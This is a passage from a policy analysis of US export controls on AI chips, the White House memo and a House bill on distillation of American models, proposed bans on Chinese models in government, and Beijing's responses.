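People on the other side, including Amodei, argued that R1 made the controls more important. DeepSeek's chief executive had named the bans on advanced chips as his real problem, which is some evidence that they hurt. But R1 doesn't prove this either. V3's training used only about 4% of the chips that Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had access to, so it is a poor test of whether the company was short of chips. DeepSeek's methods for reducing computation don't prove a shortage, because cheaper training is useful to any developer.

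Better evidence came in 2026 from Moonshot. According to The Business Times, the company expects the time between its major models to at least double if it loses all its computing power abroad. If that is right, limited access to chips does hold Chinese developers back, but the controls had still left them an important supply abroad.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Chinese companies were renting chips from cloud providers and using data centres outside China. He named ByteDance as one of the largest customers of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

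Meanwhile, the government relaxed its policy on direct chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau.

### The limit on renting chips abroad

The rule of 19 November 2026 applies to the data centres that Patel had described. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced US chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s.

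The rule is hard to evade through an intermediary because it covers indirect access and requires an exporter to find out whether the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the bureau will presume that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide this information. The bureau had reason to worry about intermediaries, since a New York Times report mentioned by The Business Times says that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf in the Malaysian state of Johor.

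The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the first five countries if they report their shipments every month. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which shops and social networks need.

How much does a limit of 750 chips restrict? Dividing the chip time that three known training runs took by 750 gives a rough answer:

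| Training run | Chip-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| V3 | 2,788,000 | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30,840,000 | 4.7 years |

A Chinese company could still turn a base model like V3 into a reasoning model within the limit, in little more than a week. It could even train V3 again, though that would take five months instead of two. It could not reasonably train a model that needs ten times as much computing. At V3's efficiency, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 12 years on 750 chips.

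So the rule would hardly have delayed R1, but it should hold back much larger models. These figures cover only what a company can rent without a licence in one data centre or several linked ones. Companies can also use chips in China, and the bureau will consider applications for larger amounts abroad case by case.

The full effect will not be visible for some time, because data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. But by late November, Asian data centres were approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand, the Business Times reported. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, though this could have other causes.

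Chip limits make a stolen model harder to use on a large scale, but they would hardly hamper a hacking group. In theory, 750 chips running a model of V3's size could generate about 300 billion tokens in a day. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they could generate 3 billion, three times what the hacking group in the earlier illustration needed.

Chip limits also give a developer that can't train a frontier model more reason to steal one, so a government that tightens chip limits should want better protection for weights. In November 2026, the United States tightened the limits and deleted its control on weights in a single rule, leaving only the voluntary partnerships to provide that protection.

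### Distillation: a memo, a bill and no sanctions

The White House took up the accusations of distillation in the memo that Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists what it commits the government to do:

- tell American AI companies what it knows about attempts to distil their models and who is behind them
- help the companies coordinate their defences
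- work out good defensive practices with them
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The first three items in the memo offer help to companies, and the fourth is a promise to consider penalties. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies ‘exploiting’ AI models* (2026) calls this a crackdown, but the memo imposed no penalties on anyone. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

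Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, and in April the companies were still sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed. A lawyer would probably conclude that exchanging lists of fraudulent accounts is legal, but a cautious one would take time to review each case. An article in Just Security points out that the antitrust authorities solved the same problem for ordinary cybersecurity with a short policy statement in 2014. Congress put the protection into law a year later. The writer's organisation has asked the authorities for guidance. Another such statement would take little effort and would probably do more against distillation than a further round of accusations.

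Congress was working on penalties through the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which The Next Web reports was introduced on 15 April and approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. Despite its name, the bill is about extracting a model's abilities through its outputs, not copying its weights. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had done this and which had supplied fraudulent accounts for it. The government would publish a list of those entities and report to Congress every year for three years.

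Officials would then decide by majority vote whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their property in the United States, but the bill would not require him to.

The assessment may be the most valuable part of the bill. The public record doesn't show how much any particular Chinese company depends on distillation, and almost everything known about it comes from the companies that complain about it. Government findings on each developer would help settle how much of China's progress came from copying. The bill will have no effect unless both chambers pass it, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

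Just Security also favours leaving sanctions to the president's discretion. He could then offer to drop the threat of sanctions if the Chinese companies stop, whereas automatic sanctions would leave him nothing to negotiate. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the companies believe he might carry out the threat.

According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the White House held back from adding Chinese companies to the Entity List before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping because it did not want to inflame tensions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation, but this had not led to a blacklisting by mid-October. Zhou reports that by then, five weeks after the government's own security agencies had named six companies, it had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models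 on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks suggested that AI companies' technical defences might make government action less necessary.

There are also practical reasons for restraint. Blacklisting a developer would make American cloud companies and others that do business with it check their customers more carefully. Freezing its assets would go further and could disrupt payments, hosting and licences. Just Security, which supports both measures in principle, says this would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

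Sanctions would also be only partly effective, because other Chinese developers can download an open-weight model that contains distilled abilities and learn from it even if its maker is blacklisted. Blacklisting DeepSeek might make its next model harder to build, but it would not affect the copies of R1 that people already have.

### Bans on using Chinese models

Within days of R1's release, the US Navy told its members to stop using DeepSeek. Later proposals go much further.

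On 1 October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop the federal government from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from their systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. According to Zhou, the ban would extend to other companies' software that runs on these models, so an American company could not sell the government an office program built on DeepSeek's weights.

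Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI). The ban would also cover "derivative models", which other people have substantially derived from a banned model by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Without this provision, a supplier could change a few weights in a DeepSeek model, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon.

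The definition is broad and would presumably include the small models that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, although the original weights were American. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company that trained its own model on R1's answers and didn't disclose it. The Pentagon would face the same difficulty proving this as OpenAI did in proving that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers.

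Governments have good reasons to keep some of these models away from their work. DeepSeek's app sends data to China, and CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models as Trump's AI Action Plan required, found that agents built on them are easy to hijack even when the weights run on American computers.

These arguments concern particular weaknesses, but the bills ban models by nationality. If Z.AI released a model that resisted hijacking better than its American rivals, the Pentagon still couldn't use it under section 1651. Lawmakers may think they can't trust a Chinese developer however well its model does on tests, which is a defensible position for military systems but less so for an office program that summarises public documents.

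Zhou expects the bills could also discourage companies that do business with the government from using Chinese models elsewhere, since keeping separate versions of a product is expensive. How easily companies could give up Chinese models depends on the alternatives. The American startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October 2026, and Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in the startup, was reportedly discussing a larger role in it.

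Private individuals and ordinary businesses in the United States could still legally use Chinese models in October 2026. The bans would protect the government from models it doesn't trust, but they don't address the theft of American models.

### China's replies

Beijing's public responses mainly addressed the accusation of distillation, which its Commerce Ministry called baseless. After the Kratsios memo, the Chinese embassy in Washington told CNN that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the US". *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) also quotes the embassy as saying that China's development came from its own dedication and from mutually beneficial international cooperation. In its statement, the embassy said that it took intellectual property rights very seriously but did not address the surrogate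 accounts that Kratsios had described.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents distillation as a pretext. It argues that the memo is part of a new round of technology controls and shows American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

The American measures partly support this reading. The FIREWALL Act and section 1651 would apply to a Chinese model even if its developer had never used Claude or ChatGPT, and the rule on renting chips applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. The US government plainly wants to slow Chinese AI for reasons other than distillation. But that doesn't make the complaint about distillation a pretext, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of what happened on their services would need an answer even if the United States had no other dispute with China.
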